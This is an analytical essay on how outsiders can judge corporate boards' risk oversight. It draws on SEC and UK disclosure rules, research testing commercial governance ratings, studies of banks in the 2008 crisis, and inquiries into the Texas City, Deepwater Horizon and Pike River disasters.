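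Software that transcribes meetings could give researchers a much better record than notes or minutes. But the law firm Skadden (2026) warns that using AI to record board meetings and draft their minutes is risky and could deter open discussion. If boards take that advice, researchers will still have to rely mostly on what the company secretary chose to write down.

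## What companies must disclose about board oversight

Most shareholders never see a board's minutes, so they learn about its oversight from what the company publishes. Regulators decide what these disclosures must cover. Because all listed companies answer roughly the same questions every year, outsiders can compare thousands of boards, which no one could do with filmed meetings or confidential ratings. But each company writes its own answers, and readers can't check them against what happened in the boardroom.

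### The American rule on risk oversight

Since 2010, American companies have had to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in their proxy statements. According to Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023), the description should cover, for example, how the board oversees risk and how that oversight affects its leadership structure. Companies must also disclose whether one person is both chair and chief executive, and why they think the arrangement suits them.

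The SEC adopted the rule in December 2009. Its proposal had referred to the board's role in "risk management", but commenters pointed out that managers manage risk and the board oversees those managers. The SEC changed the wording to "risk oversight" and left companies free to decide how to answer. A company can explain whether the full board or a committee oversees risk, and whether the managers who handle risk day to day report to directors. It does not have to disclose what the directors learned during the year, what they asked or what they changed.

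Some commenters warned the SEC that such a vague requirement would produce boilerplate, and they seem to have been right. According to NC State's *Board Risk Oversight*, the accounting firm Deloitte read about 400 proxy statements from the rule's first year and found that most boards treated risk oversight as very important and as a job for all the directors. By 2025 the disclosures had become longer but no less uniform. *Risk Management* (2026), a blog post for securities lawyers, describes a review that found that year's proxy statements in "a bit of a rut". They typically begin with a table showing which committee oversees which risk, then describe the company's risk programme, and end with more detail on the biggest risks.

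The chemical company with the overdue relief valves has a safety committee, so it could fill in such a table well. A shareholder would probably prefer its proxy statement to that of the company whose board took two tanks out of service but has no safety committee.

In 2022, by Orrick's count, the SEC's staff sent companies at least 36 letters asking for a fuller discussion of the board's role in risk oversight. Such letters can lead companies to describe their committees and reporting lines in more detail, but the rule still doesn't require them to say what the directors did.

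### The American rule on cyber risk

In 2023 the SEC added a more specific rule on cybersecurity. The rule, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* in the eCFR, requires a company to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, name any committee responsible for that oversight, and explain how the board or committee learns about the risk. The company must also describe which managers handle cyber risk and their relevant expertise.

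The SEC had proposed that companies also disclose whether any director was a cybersecurity expert, and name that person, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra, but it dropped the idea. Readers therefore learn more about managers' cybersecurity qualifications than about those of the directors who oversee them.

Asking how directors hear of the risk improves on the 2009 rule, because boards often fail at this step. But a company could comply by writing only that its audit committee oversees cyber risk and receives a quarterly report from the head of information security. Commonwealth Bank could have written something equally reassuring about money laundering in the years when its audit committee received summaries but did not routinely see the auditors' most serious reports.

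### Whether the American rules will survive

As of late November 2026, the SEC does not appear to have changed or formally proposed to repeal either rule, but it is reviewing line by line the regulation that contains both. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) lists the main proposals so far, including simpler disclosure of executives' pay, half-yearly instead of quarterly reports, and an end to the federal right of shareholders to put proposals in a company's proxy statement. None of the listed proposals is aimed at risk oversight or cybersecurity.

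That may soon change. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* expects a further proposal that could cover cybersecurity and corporate governance. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining what companies disclose about cyber policies and governance, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC has already proposed to withdraw its climate disclosure rules, which never took effect. They would have required companies to disclose who was responsible for overseeing climate risk, as NACD's *SEC Rule on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2024) explains.

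### Britain's Provision 29

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026, a board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective, as well as describing its oversight. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a rule that nobody may fill a tank whose relief valve is overdue for inspection.

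Boards already had to review their controls every year and report on the review. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code overview* explains that the board must now describe how it monitored and reviewed the controls, declare whether the material ones were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them. The declaration covers controls over finance, operations, reporting and legal compliance. Like the code's other provisions, this one is "comply or explain".

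The United States has had stricter but narrower rules since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the Enron scandal. The Act covers only controls over financial reporting, but it makes the chief executive and finance chief personally responsible for compliance. The SEC enforces it, and at larger companies an outside auditor must attest to management's assessment of those controls. Provision 29, by contrast, requires no auditor's opinion and leaves shareholders to judge what the board has written. Under a May 2026 proposal, about 81% of companies that report to the SEC would be exempt from the auditor's attestation, including many smaller ones that already are, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026).

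Even if no auditor checks it, a declaration is more useful than a description because it can turn out to be wrong. If the chemical company's board declared its valve inspections effective in December and a neglected valve failed in February, shareholders would have a precise statement to question. But the declaration applies only to a single day, so a company that had overdue inspections from January to November and cleared the backlog just before its year end could truthfully declare the control effective.

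### How ready companies are

The first declarations are due in 2027, so the evidence to date is about preparation. In 2023 the FRC checked how 100 companies reported under the old version of Provision 29, which already covered all material controls.

| What the company's annual report did | Companies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reported that the board had reviewed the controls | 84 |
| Reported on whether they were effective | 69 |
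| Went beyond financial controls | 57 |
| Covered all material controls | 27 |

The last figure is the most worrying because only about a quarter of companies were reporting on all their material controls, and the new declaration must cover all of them. A year later, the FRC examined risk reporting in 130 annual reports for its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024). It found that 25 companies had not made clear whether they had reviewed their controls, and that none had adopted the new provision early.

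The latest findings are more encouraging but less precise. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) covered the annual reports of 100 randomly selected companies. More than half mentioned the new provision, and many of those described their preparations for it. However, a mention alone is weak evidence that a company is ready.

### Activities and outcomes

The FRC's 2025 review also shows that companies rarely report the results of their boards' work. The FRC asks them to cut generic statements that give readers little or no insight, such as "People are central to our success," which no company would deny and readers could not disprove.

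A disclosure that can be checked might read as follows (the figures are invented): "In March the board learned that 18% of our maintenance engineers had left in the past year. It approved higher pay for them in April, and 9% left in the following twelve months." An auditor could check both percentages against the personnel records and the decision against the minutes. The pay rise may not be why fewer engineers left, but shareholders would know what the board learned, what it did and what happened next.

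Most of the better examples in the review fall between these two. The estate agent Foxtons listed what its board did in 2024 to improve the company's culture, including receiving training, making staff more aware of how to report concerns, and improving the material directors use to monitor culture. These actions are specific, and the FRC praises the passage as clear and concise. But a reader still can't tell whether employees became more willing to report concerns, which a staff survey or the number of reports might have shown.

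The FRC then cites the consumer health company Haleon as an example of effective reporting on outcomes. Haleon's board reviewed the company's culture in depth, which resulted in a "road map" with milestones and measures of success. The quoted passage describes a plan rather than an outcome, and it leaves out what was wrong with the culture, what the milestones are and whether the company has reached any of them. If the regulator treats this as good practice, companies have little reason to disclose more.

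Many reports do not describe what the board did. Under the code, directors should promote the culture they want, but in 2024 only 4 of 100 companies explained how their board did so. Another 28 mentioned the board's role without explaining it. In 2025 the FRC still found reporting on this subject weak across much of its sample. Similarly, about 97% of companies treated cyber risk as a principal risk or as part of one, but only 66% highlighted the board's oversight of it.

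Companies have a motive to report activities rather than outcomes. A board can make sure it has training to report by deciding to receive some, but it can't be sure that fewer engineers will leave. Once it publishes the number who left, shareholders will also expect to see that figure the following year.

### Whether the text carries information

There appears to be little direct research on whether these statements reveal anything about a board. The most relevant study, *Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board's role in risk oversight substantive?* (Beasley, Branson and colleagues, 2020), found that companies which disclosed more specific information about risk oversight tended to be those that independent assessors rated highest for management and governance. Companies that simply disclosed more did not show the same pattern.

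This suggests that some companies use their freedom under the 2009 rule to write something meaningful, which a careful reader can use. But the comparison is with another assessor's opinion, not with later losses. If the assessors also read the proxy statements, good writing could have improved their ratings. Well-run companies may also employ better lawyers, who write better disclosures.

The cyber rule makes a stronger test possible. The SEC requires companies to disclose material cyber incidents when they happen and to describe the board's oversight every year in machine-readable form. A researcher could therefore sort companies by how specific their descriptions are and count the incidents that follow. Suppose 1% of the roughly 4,700 companies listed on American exchanges disclosed such an incident in a year, and companies with vague descriptions had twice the risk of the others. If each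 group contained half the companies, the researcher would expect about 31 incidents in the vague group and 16 in the specific group. If specificity were unrelated to risk, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. A second year of data would make the test much stronger.

The incident count could also make better oversight appear to cause more incidents. A company whose directors take cyber risk seriously may detect attacks that a careless company never notices, and each company decides for itself whether an incident is material.

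Researchers could also compare a company's text from one year to the next. In 2024 the FRC did this for risk reporting and was encouraged that many companies had updated theirs, particularly on how they were reducing their main risks. Repetition is hard to interpret, though, because a board whose committees have not changed can accurately publish the same paragraph twice. The stock market's reaction to a proxy statement is even less helpful, since the statement also contains news about pay and board candidates that could move the share price.

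### Whether disclosure changes what boards do

A defender of these rules can argue that writing the disclosures does some good even if the text is dull. Suppose the chemical company's general counsel has to explain how directors learn about cyber risk, and discovers that they don't. He will find it much easier to arrange a quarterly report to the audit committee than to disclose that directors receive no information on the subject.

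SEC chairman Paul Atkins dislikes some of these disclosure rules because he thinks they pressure companies to change their behaviour. For example, a company that has no pay committee must explain why. Atkins argues that a company may set one up to be safe, whether or not it needs one, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that he and a senior colleague have called this kind of pressure "regulation by shaming". Atkins was making an argument about incentives, not reporting a study, but critics and defenders of disclosure agree that it changes behaviour.

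Some British evidence suggests that having to disclose departures from a governance code leads companies to comply with it. In the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) yearly samples, the number of companies that disclosed a departure from at least one provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. The largest drop came in 2024, and the FRC attributes it mainly to companies bringing executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. Companies had told the FRC they worried that shareholders would vote against them if they explained a departure instead of complying. But old pension contracts were also expiring, and the FRC samples different companies each year, so disclosure can't explain the whole decline.

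Pension contributions are easy to check because anyone can compare two percentages. Shareholders can't see whether directors question the head of safety, so a company under pressure to show good oversight will tend to add things shareholders can see, such as a committee or a regular report. The FRC's experience with culture is consistent with this. It has repeatedly asked companies to explain what their directors do to promote culture, and most still don't.

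Provision 29 could have more effect because directors who must declare that a control works have a reason to ask for proof. At the chemical company, somebody would have to tell the directors how many valve inspections were overdue before they approved the declaration, but only if the board counted those inspections among its material controls. The provision does not require the board to publish its list of material controls.

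## Governance ratings and their power to predict

In 2000, *Chief Executive* magazine named the board of Enron, an American energy company, one of the five best in the country. The magazine praised the directors' credentials and attendance, as Johnson (2002) reported in the *Washington Post*. The audit committee included a former dean of Stanford's business school and a former head of the federal commission that regulates futures trading. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after using partnerships to conceal its debt problems.

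The magazine was right about the credentials and the attendance. But according to minutes from 1999 and 2000, the audit committee rarely spent more than 75 minutes with Enron's executives. An inquiry the board commissioned after the collapse faulted the directors for not demanding more information or probing what they had. The directors answered that managers, lawyers and accountants they trusted had misled them. Both accounts could be true, and a list of names with an attendance record could not have revealed either the lack of probing or the deception.

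Board Options, a website for directors, notes that Enron met many basic governance benchmarks, such as a qualified, independent audit committee. Chief Executive's *America's Best & Worst Boards* says its judges also look for limits on conflicts of interest. Yet Enron had given several directors consulting contracts or donated to their favourite charities. The directors' lawyer called these ties insignificant, and the judges may have agreed.

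Commercial rating firms score thousands of boards, while a magazine can study only a few. The firms sell their ratings to investors and, like the indexes that now grade AI developers, rely heavily on what companies disclose.

### How raters produce a score

A rater typically checks each company against a list of features it considers good practice, weights each feature and adds up the points. Suppose it awards 40 points for a majority of independent directors, 30 for separating the posts of chair and chief executive, 20 for a safety committee and 10 for a director who knows the industry. The chemical company with the overdue relief valves earns all 100. The company whose board took two tanks out of service has no safety committee, and its chief executive also chairs the board, so it earns at most 50.

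Many raters then compare each company with its peers. If the chemical company's 100 points are more than 90% of other chemical companies received, it is in the 90th percentile. A percentile can't show whether the whole industry is bad at oversight, because half the companies will always be in the top half. A company can also fall in the ranking without changing anything if its competitors add safety committees.

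Governance ratings depend heavily on how features are weighted, and raters choose the weights in different ways. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises shareholders on how to vote, said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests comparing features of governance with 16 measures of risk and performance. It then weighted the features by how closely they matched companies' past results. But even if no feature were connected with performance, about 200 of 4,000 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A formula built this way may therefore fail to predict future results.

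GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) weighted its answers "according to investor interest", which favours whatever investors already care about. Analysts at The Corporate Library used their own judgement rather than checklists to look for red flags. Audit Integrity searched mainly for accounting patterns that resembled past frauds.

### Four ratings tested against later events

ISS said its ratings could have helped some investment managers avoid the "gigantic losses" at Enron and WorldCom, and GMI promised that well-governed companies would earn superior returns over time. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested such claims using the four rating firms' ratings of American companies at the end of 2005.

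| Rating firm | Main ingredients | Form of the score | American companies rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 64 features of governance, from filings and company surveys | Percentile within the industry | 5,059 |
| GMI | Hundreds of questions with the answers yes, no or not disclosed | 1 to 10 | 1,565 |
| The Corporate Library | Analysts' judgement of four areas, including the board and executive pay | A to F | 1,906 |
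| Audit Integrity | Mostly accounting data, with some governance measures | 0 to 100 | 6,714 |

The correlation between the ISS and GMI scores was 0.48, but for every other pair of raters it was between -0.01 and 0.08. An investor who switched from ISS to The Corporate Library would therefore have received almost unrelated scores for the same companies.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because Audit Integrity mainly rated accounts rather than boards. The Corporate Library also published a separate score, based on a checklist of best practices, that did not count towards its main rating. It correlated at about 0.45 with the ISS rating and 0.32 with GMI's. So the raters agreed moderately when they counted the same visible features, but hardly at all once The Corporate Library's analysts used their judgement.

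ISS's scores for companies' defences against hostile takeovers were also inconsistent from one year to the next. Companies seldom change these defences, yet ISS's scores for 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's. Daines and colleagues suspect that ISS had changed its formula, which it did periodically to reflect what it called market trends.

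The researchers tested whether highly rated companies later had fewer bad outcomes and better financial results. They counted 419 companies that had to correct their reported revenue or expenses for financial years from 2004 to 2007, and 191 class-action lawsuits in the two years after the rating date. They also measured profits relative to assets, market value relative to book value, and share returns from January 2006 to September 2007 beyond what standard risk measures would predict.

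For most outcomes, the researchers ran each test twice, adding controls the second time. Controls are other facts that might explain the outcome, such as the company's size, debts or earlier profits.

| Did companies with higher ratings do better? | ISS | GMI | The Corporate Library | Audit Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer corrections to accounts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fewer class-action lawsuits | No | Only with controls | Only without controls | Yes |
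| Higher profits relative to assets | No | No | Only without controls | Yes |
| Higher market value | Weakly, with controls | Only with controls | Only without controls | No |
| Higher share returns than expected | No | No | Yes | Yes |

ISS, the largest rater, had the worst record. In tests without control variables, companies with higher ISS ratings faced more lawsuits. ISS also seemed to make little use of its own ratings, since they were only weakly related to its voting recommendations to shareholders.

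Audit Integrity's ratings were the best predictors in the study. Shares in the tenth of companies it rated lowest underperformed expectations by about 0.86% a month. But this is weak evidence that anyone can rate a board, because Audit Integrity's scores largely measured something other than governance. More than 90 facts about governance together explained less than 5% of the variation in its scores, compared with almost half for ISS.

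The tests had weaknesses. Some of the faulty accounts predated the ratings, and a company can correct its accounts because its board has started asking questions. The tests also covered less than two years of share returns and ended before the worst of the financial crisis. Still, they mostly used outcomes that the raters claimed to predict. The journal version, published two years later as *Rating the ratings* (2010), concluded that the ratings did not provide useful information for shareholders.

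### Why most flagged boards are sound

The Corporate Library claimed to have flagged seven boards as likely to run into trouble, including those of Enron and WorldCom, well before their companies collapsed. That record would be impressive if it had flagged only ten boards in total, but poor if it had flagged a thousand. Judging a rating requires knowing how many boards it flagged wrongly, which depends heavily on how rare bad boards are.

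Suppose 2% of boards are seriously deficient, and a rating flags 70% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. Most people would consider this a fairly good rating. For 1,000 boards, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously deficient boards | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Other boards | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 210 flagged boards, or about 7%, are deficient. The rating is unlikely to wrongly flag any given sound board, but there are 49 sound boards for every deficient one, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. Reducing these false alarms would improve the rating most. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of sound boards, 22% of flagged boards would be deficient. Catching all 20 deficient boards without reducing false alarms would raise that share only from 7% to 9%.

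A flagged board is still more than three times as likely to be deficient as a board picked at random, and fewer than 1% of unflagged boards are deficient. An investor with 1,000 holdings could sensibly question the 210 flagged boards first, but voting against the directors of all 210 companies would punish 196 sound boards.

Daines and colleagues tested whether GMI's rating helped predict which companies would later correct their accounts. Of the 1,489 companies they examined, 108 did. A model using only ordinary financial data, such as debts and market value, flagged 98 companies and was right about 11. With GMI's rating added, it flagged 240 and was right about 28. The rating helped the model find 17 more of the companies in trouble, but the share of flags that were correct barely rose, from about 11% to about 12%.

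The model's overall accuracy fell from 88% to 80%. Predicting that no company would correct its accounts would have been right 93% of the time, so overall accuracy is a bad way to judge forecasts of rare events. An investor may accept many false alarms to avoid one disaster. However, the researchers built and tested the model on the same companies, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### What an index assumes

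Academic governance indices are easier to examine than commercial ratings because researchers publish their components. In *The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (2008), Bhagat, Bolton and Romano found no consistent relation between these indices and company performance. They think the same is true of commercial ratings, some of which closely resemble the academic indices.

They blame two assumptions. The first is that the same features are good for every company, although a young software firm and a chemical producer may need quite different boards. The second is that each feature always makes the others more useful, when one may replace another. A company whose largest shareholder calls the chief executive every week may have less need for a watchful board, but an index would still give it a lower score for not having one.

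Cause and effect can also run in both directions. Suppose a company does badly and shareholders force it to appoint more independent directors. If its profits stay low for another two years, board independence will be associated with poor performance, even if the new directors are helping the company.

If they had to choose one measure, Bhagat and colleagues would replace the indices with the value of the shares that a typical independent director owns. In their research, this predicted performance better overall. Directors with their own money at stake have a reason to pay attention. But the research measured financial performance, and a director with a large shareholding might be slower, for example, to shut down two profitable tanks when work on their valves is overdue.

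### Errors in the underlying data

Raters and researchers also need accurate data. The most widely used academic measure, the G-Index, mostly counts defences against takeovers, and for years almost nobody checked its underlying data. Its creators found that shares in companies with few such defences had earned higher returns, which helped commercial raters sell their products.

For *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021), Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues collected over 25 years of charters, companies' founding legal documents, from thousands of listed American firms. They compared the charters with the G-Index and estimated that its error rate exceeded 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between good governance and higher returns.

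Small error rates add up when an index counts many features. If it counts 24 and coders get each one wrong 7% of the time, more than four out of five companies will have at least one mistake in their total. Such errors may have survived so long because checking for them was expensive. Researchers writing in ProMarket (2021) estimated that the state would charge half a million dollars in fees for the charters of the Delaware companies in their sample.

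Coders often got takeover defences wrong, even though these are set out in legal documents. Takeover defences have little to do with whether directors question the head of safety, but coders are unlikely to do better with facts about a board that are written down less precisely.

Even with perfect data, an index might not measure what its name suggests. *Corporate governance indices and construct validity* argues that it is uncertain whether most governance indices do, and suggests caution in using research based on them to justify changes to a company's governance or a country's laws.

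### Banks in the 2008 crisis

A financial crisis is one of the few chances to test measures of boards against rare, very large losses, because many banks face the same danger at once. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those whose boards were more independent had worse share returns during the 2007–2008 crisis. Beltratti and Stulz also found that banks did worse if their boards were ones that governance experts considered friendlier to shareholders.

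Erkens and his colleagues found that banks with more independent boards had raised more new capital during the crisis. Selling new shares at a low price hurts existing shareholders, but the money helps protect the bank's creditors. Directors who insisted on raising capital may have been overseeing risk well, even though doing so would have lowered their banks' share returns. Poor returns therefore do not show that independent directors made banks more dangerous, but the number of independent directors still did not identify the banks whose shareholders would lose least.

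Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more success by looking at how banks organised their risk management. They used the public filings of 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system, to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether one official was responsible for risk across the whole bank, how important that official was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

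The study focused mainly on tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly 12 or 13 days. Banks with higher index scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. According to an earlier version of the paper, the banks that scored well in 2006 also held fewer mortgage-backed securities, the investments at the centre of the crisis. This makes the result more convincing, because it suggests how these banks avoided some of the losses.

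In normal years, by contrast, the index had no connection with share returns. An investor who tested it from 2003 to 2006 would have found no link between strong risk management and higher returns, and might well have stopped paying for the data just before he needed it. Protection against rare disasters, and any measure of that protection, can look worthless for a long time.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers, in which case the risk managers themselves achieve little. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, which is some evidence that certain banks had a lasting appetite for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by comparing each bank with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's risk management score was higher, its tail risk the next year tended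 to be lower. The two researchers believe that a bank's appetite for risk and its risk management both matter, and that their effects are very hard to separate.

The researchers also built the index after the crisis. They took the scores from older filings, but they chose what to include when they already knew that risk management had failed at many banks. The 72 banks all went through the same crisis, so they are not 72 independent tests, and the next crisis may expose different weaknesses. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed when interest rates rose, not because of bad mortgages.

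### Why risk management may be a better thing to rate

An independent director can question management only about problems she has heard of. Someone has to find the problem, measure it, have the courage to report it, and be senior enough that executives can't ignore the report. Measures of risk management cover this work, while board composition mostly shows who would receive any report. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders that measured the risk manager's power by his share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Where that share was higher, fewer borrowers defaulted.

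Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more independent boards tended to have stronger risk management, but those whose independent directors had more experience in finance tended to have weaker risk management. They think that experienced directors may substitute for strong risk management. If so, a bank that sensibly relied on one would score lower on a rating that gave points for both.

For the chemical company, a rater could ask whether the head of safety reports directly to the board, meets the safety committee without other executives, and can shut down a tank without approval from anyone whose pay depends on output. These questions are still about structure, but they bear more directly on whether the directors learn about the backlog of valve inspections and what happens next. Companies could respond by giving the head of safety a better title but no more power. Ellul and Yerramilli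 considered a similar possibility, that banks appoint powerless risk managers to satisfy supervisors. If all banks had done that, the index should not have predicted anything. The index might predict less once companies knew that investors were using it.

### How the raters replied

The raters first complained about the researchers' methods. But RiskMetrics, which had bought ISS three years earlier, dropped its single governance score in February 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). A former corporate lawyer described the researchers' study as the "straw that broke the camel's back". RiskMetrics began rating companies separately in four categories, no longer graded them against their peers, and stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS courses.

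Raters can defend their scores better as a prompt for further research than by complaining about methods. GMI presented its rating as a way to measure risk alongside ordinary financial analysis, and an investor who uses a low score only as a reason to look harder does not need it to be right very often. Some investors may also want the underlying facts more than the score, since collecting data on thousands of boards is expensive. In a 2007 survey that Daines and colleagues cite, directors said a low score was almost as important a reason to monitor their company more closely as missing analysts' profit forecasts. If the score is wrong, however, this extra attention goes to the wrong companies.

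The raters could also argue that a different statistical model would show their scores to be more useful. Daines and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that the raters publish the right model and regularly report how well it predicts.

Since then, GMI, The Corporate Library and Audit Integrity have merged, and the index company MSCI has bought the combined business. ISS has returned to an overall score, the Governance QualityScore, which runs from 1 for the lowest governance risk to 10 for the highest. No independent study since 2020 seems to have tested the newer commercial ratings as thoroughly as Daines and colleagues tested the old ones. A rater could make such a test easy, without revealing its formula, if it published all its scores on a fixed date and left them unchanged while outsiders tracked what happened to the companies.

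## Inquiries into boards after industrial disasters

An inquiry after a disaster may spend years on one or two boards, while a rating firm knows a little about thousands. If a tank at the chemical company burst, investigators could start with the failed relief valve and work backwards to the postponed inspection, the manager who agreed to the delay, the paper that reached the directors, and what the directors asked about it.

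Disaster investigators can demand documents, as bank supervisors can, and some can also question directors under oath. Investigators know which failure to trace, whereas supervisors don't know which of a bank's many weaknesses will destroy it. However, knowing what went wrong exposes investigators to hindsight bias.

### Three disasters and three tests

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP created and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker.

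The panel's eleven members included chemical engineers, a union official and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. They and their staff visited BP's five American refineries, held public meetings nearby, and interviewed refinery staff and corporate managers. They also surveyed the workforce, reviewed selected documents, sent in technical consultants and asked other companies how they managed the same dangers. Because BP had created the panel, the panel had to rely on the company's cooperation. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame. It judged BP against a standard of excellence in safety, which a board could fail to meet while obeying every law and doing no worse than its competitors.

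An explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men on November 19, 2010. The government appointed a judge, a consultant and an Australian mine safety official to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012). They took sworn evidence from witnesses, including the mining company's chairman, and read the company's minutes, emails and incident reports. The commission asked whether directors had taken steps to make sure that managers were assessing and controlling the dangers. Directors could fail this test without knowing that anything was wrong, because finding out was part of their job.

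Seven months before Pike River, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) includes a chapter on the boards of both companies. The chapter examines whether they paid as much attention to preventing major accidents as to minor injuries and commercial risk, and compares them with good practice in other countries. The agency accepted that both companies appeared to have met the legal requirements for disclosure.

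The governance chapter relies mainly on public records such as annual reports, so it has much less evidence than the Royal Commission about what directors said to each other. The agency could issue subpoenas, but Transocean did not cooperate, and the Justice Department was suing to make it comply more than two years after the blowout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Investigators must also be willing to examine the board. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* complains that a separate national commission on the oil spill ignored the role of BP's directors.

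### Why injury rates reassured directors

Most refinery accidents, such as a slip on the stairs or a truck crash, hurt one person at a time. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once. A chemical company could cut its injury rate sharply with handrails, goggles and a speed limit while its relief valves corroded, and its board would see the injury figures improve until a tank burst.

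The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken significant improvements in personal safety for a sign that its refineries were also managing process safety acceptably, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". BP's board monitored process safety through information that corporate managers presented to it, and even an honest report to directors will mostly be about injuries if that is mostly what the company counts. The panel concluded that there appeared to be a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

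BP's public reporting still relied on the same kind of measure four years after Texas City. Its 2009 annual report, the last before Macondo, gave figures for injuries, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions, which it connected with safety. The injury rate had fallen from 0.48 in 2007 to 0.34. BP also reported that its refining and marketing business had reduced major incidents by 90% since 2005, but did not give the number of incidents, so readers could not tell whether they had fallen from ten to one or from a hundred to ten. The directors received more information than the shareholders did, including some measures of process safety.

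Transocean went further and based part of its bonuses on such figures. In 2009, financial results determined 70% of the bonuses, new rigs 10% and safety 20%. The safety part depended on injury rates, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous objects that fell on its rigs. None of these measured whether a crew could control a well. They were not a good guide to deaths either. Transocean announced its lowest injury rate ever for 2009, although four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs that year.

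In 2011, the year after the Macondo blowout, Transocean described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", by its own measures, and disclosed bonuses that reflected this assessment. Its chief executive apologised after a public outcry. The board's health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, while its audit committee met 17 times.

Boards understandably like injury rates, because a large company has enough injuries for directors to see a trend. Major explosions may be decades apart, so to follow process safety directors need leading indicators, which are measurements that should change before an accident, such as the number of overdue inspections.

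### Whether bad news travelled up

Better measures help only if somebody passes them on. Pike River's files contained reports of methane spikes, ventilation problems and people bypassing safety devices. The Royal Commission found that the company had not analysed or responded to much of this information. If it had, it would have noticed several warning signs of an underground explosion.

The chairman, John Dow, testified that he did not know workers had bypassed safety devices, or that methane had frequently risen above 5%, roughly the level at which it can explode in air. Barrett (2011) reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* that Dow had expected managers to bring these problems to the board's monthly meetings. He accepted that the system had failed because the directors had not heard about them.

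Directors had several other ways to find out about the mine's safety problems. An insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion, but the board did not know its results. A mine safety consultant had made eight visits and found serious problems with legal compliance, but the board's health and safety committee knew little about them. The committee was supposed to meet at least every six months but had not met for 13 months when the mine exploded. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, the mine manager reassured the board four days before the explosion that methane was more of a nuisance than a significant problem.

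At BP's refineries, managers and workers could fail to pass on bad news long before it reached a director. The Baker Panel found that three of the five refineries lacked a trusting, open environment between managers and workers. On the Deepwater Horizon, every Transocean worker had to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe. Some hesitated to write honest cards because they feared somebody would be punished. Others filled in pointless cards to meet the daily quota, and crew members said safety meetings discussed how many cards people had submitted, not what was on them. A director who saw thousands of cards a month might have thought workers felt free to speak.

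In September 2009, seven months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Transocean's president emailed several senior managers that he was "not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators". He wrote that the company's measures had nothing to do with preventing accidents because they only counted different kinds of incident. A company's leaders can therefore understand the problem and still be using the wrong measures months later.

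### Whether anyone checked management's account

The Royal Commission's most revealing evidence about Pike River's board concerns the company's decision to put the mine's main fan underground. Underground coal mines need a large fan to clear methane, and operators normally put it on the surface. The commission found no evidence of any other coal mine in the world with its main fan underground. An explosion was more likely to damage the fan there and leave the mine without ventilation, and a fault in the fan's motor could ignite the gas.

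In February 2007, managers and outside specialists met to assess the risks. People kept leaving and returning, many questions remained open, and the company wrote four drafts of the report but never finished it. Some risk ratings in the drafts fell from high to low because of precautions that Pike never took, such as making the underground fan explosion-proof. That September, Pike moved the site of the fan from stone into coal but did not repeat the assessment.

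Managers told the board that there was "no legislative or technical barrier" to the plan and that engineers could solve the identified problems. According to the minutes, the directors appear to have accepted this without question. In July 2008 they approved the money for the fans. Dow knew of no other coal mine with a similar arrangement, but he considered it a matter for management.

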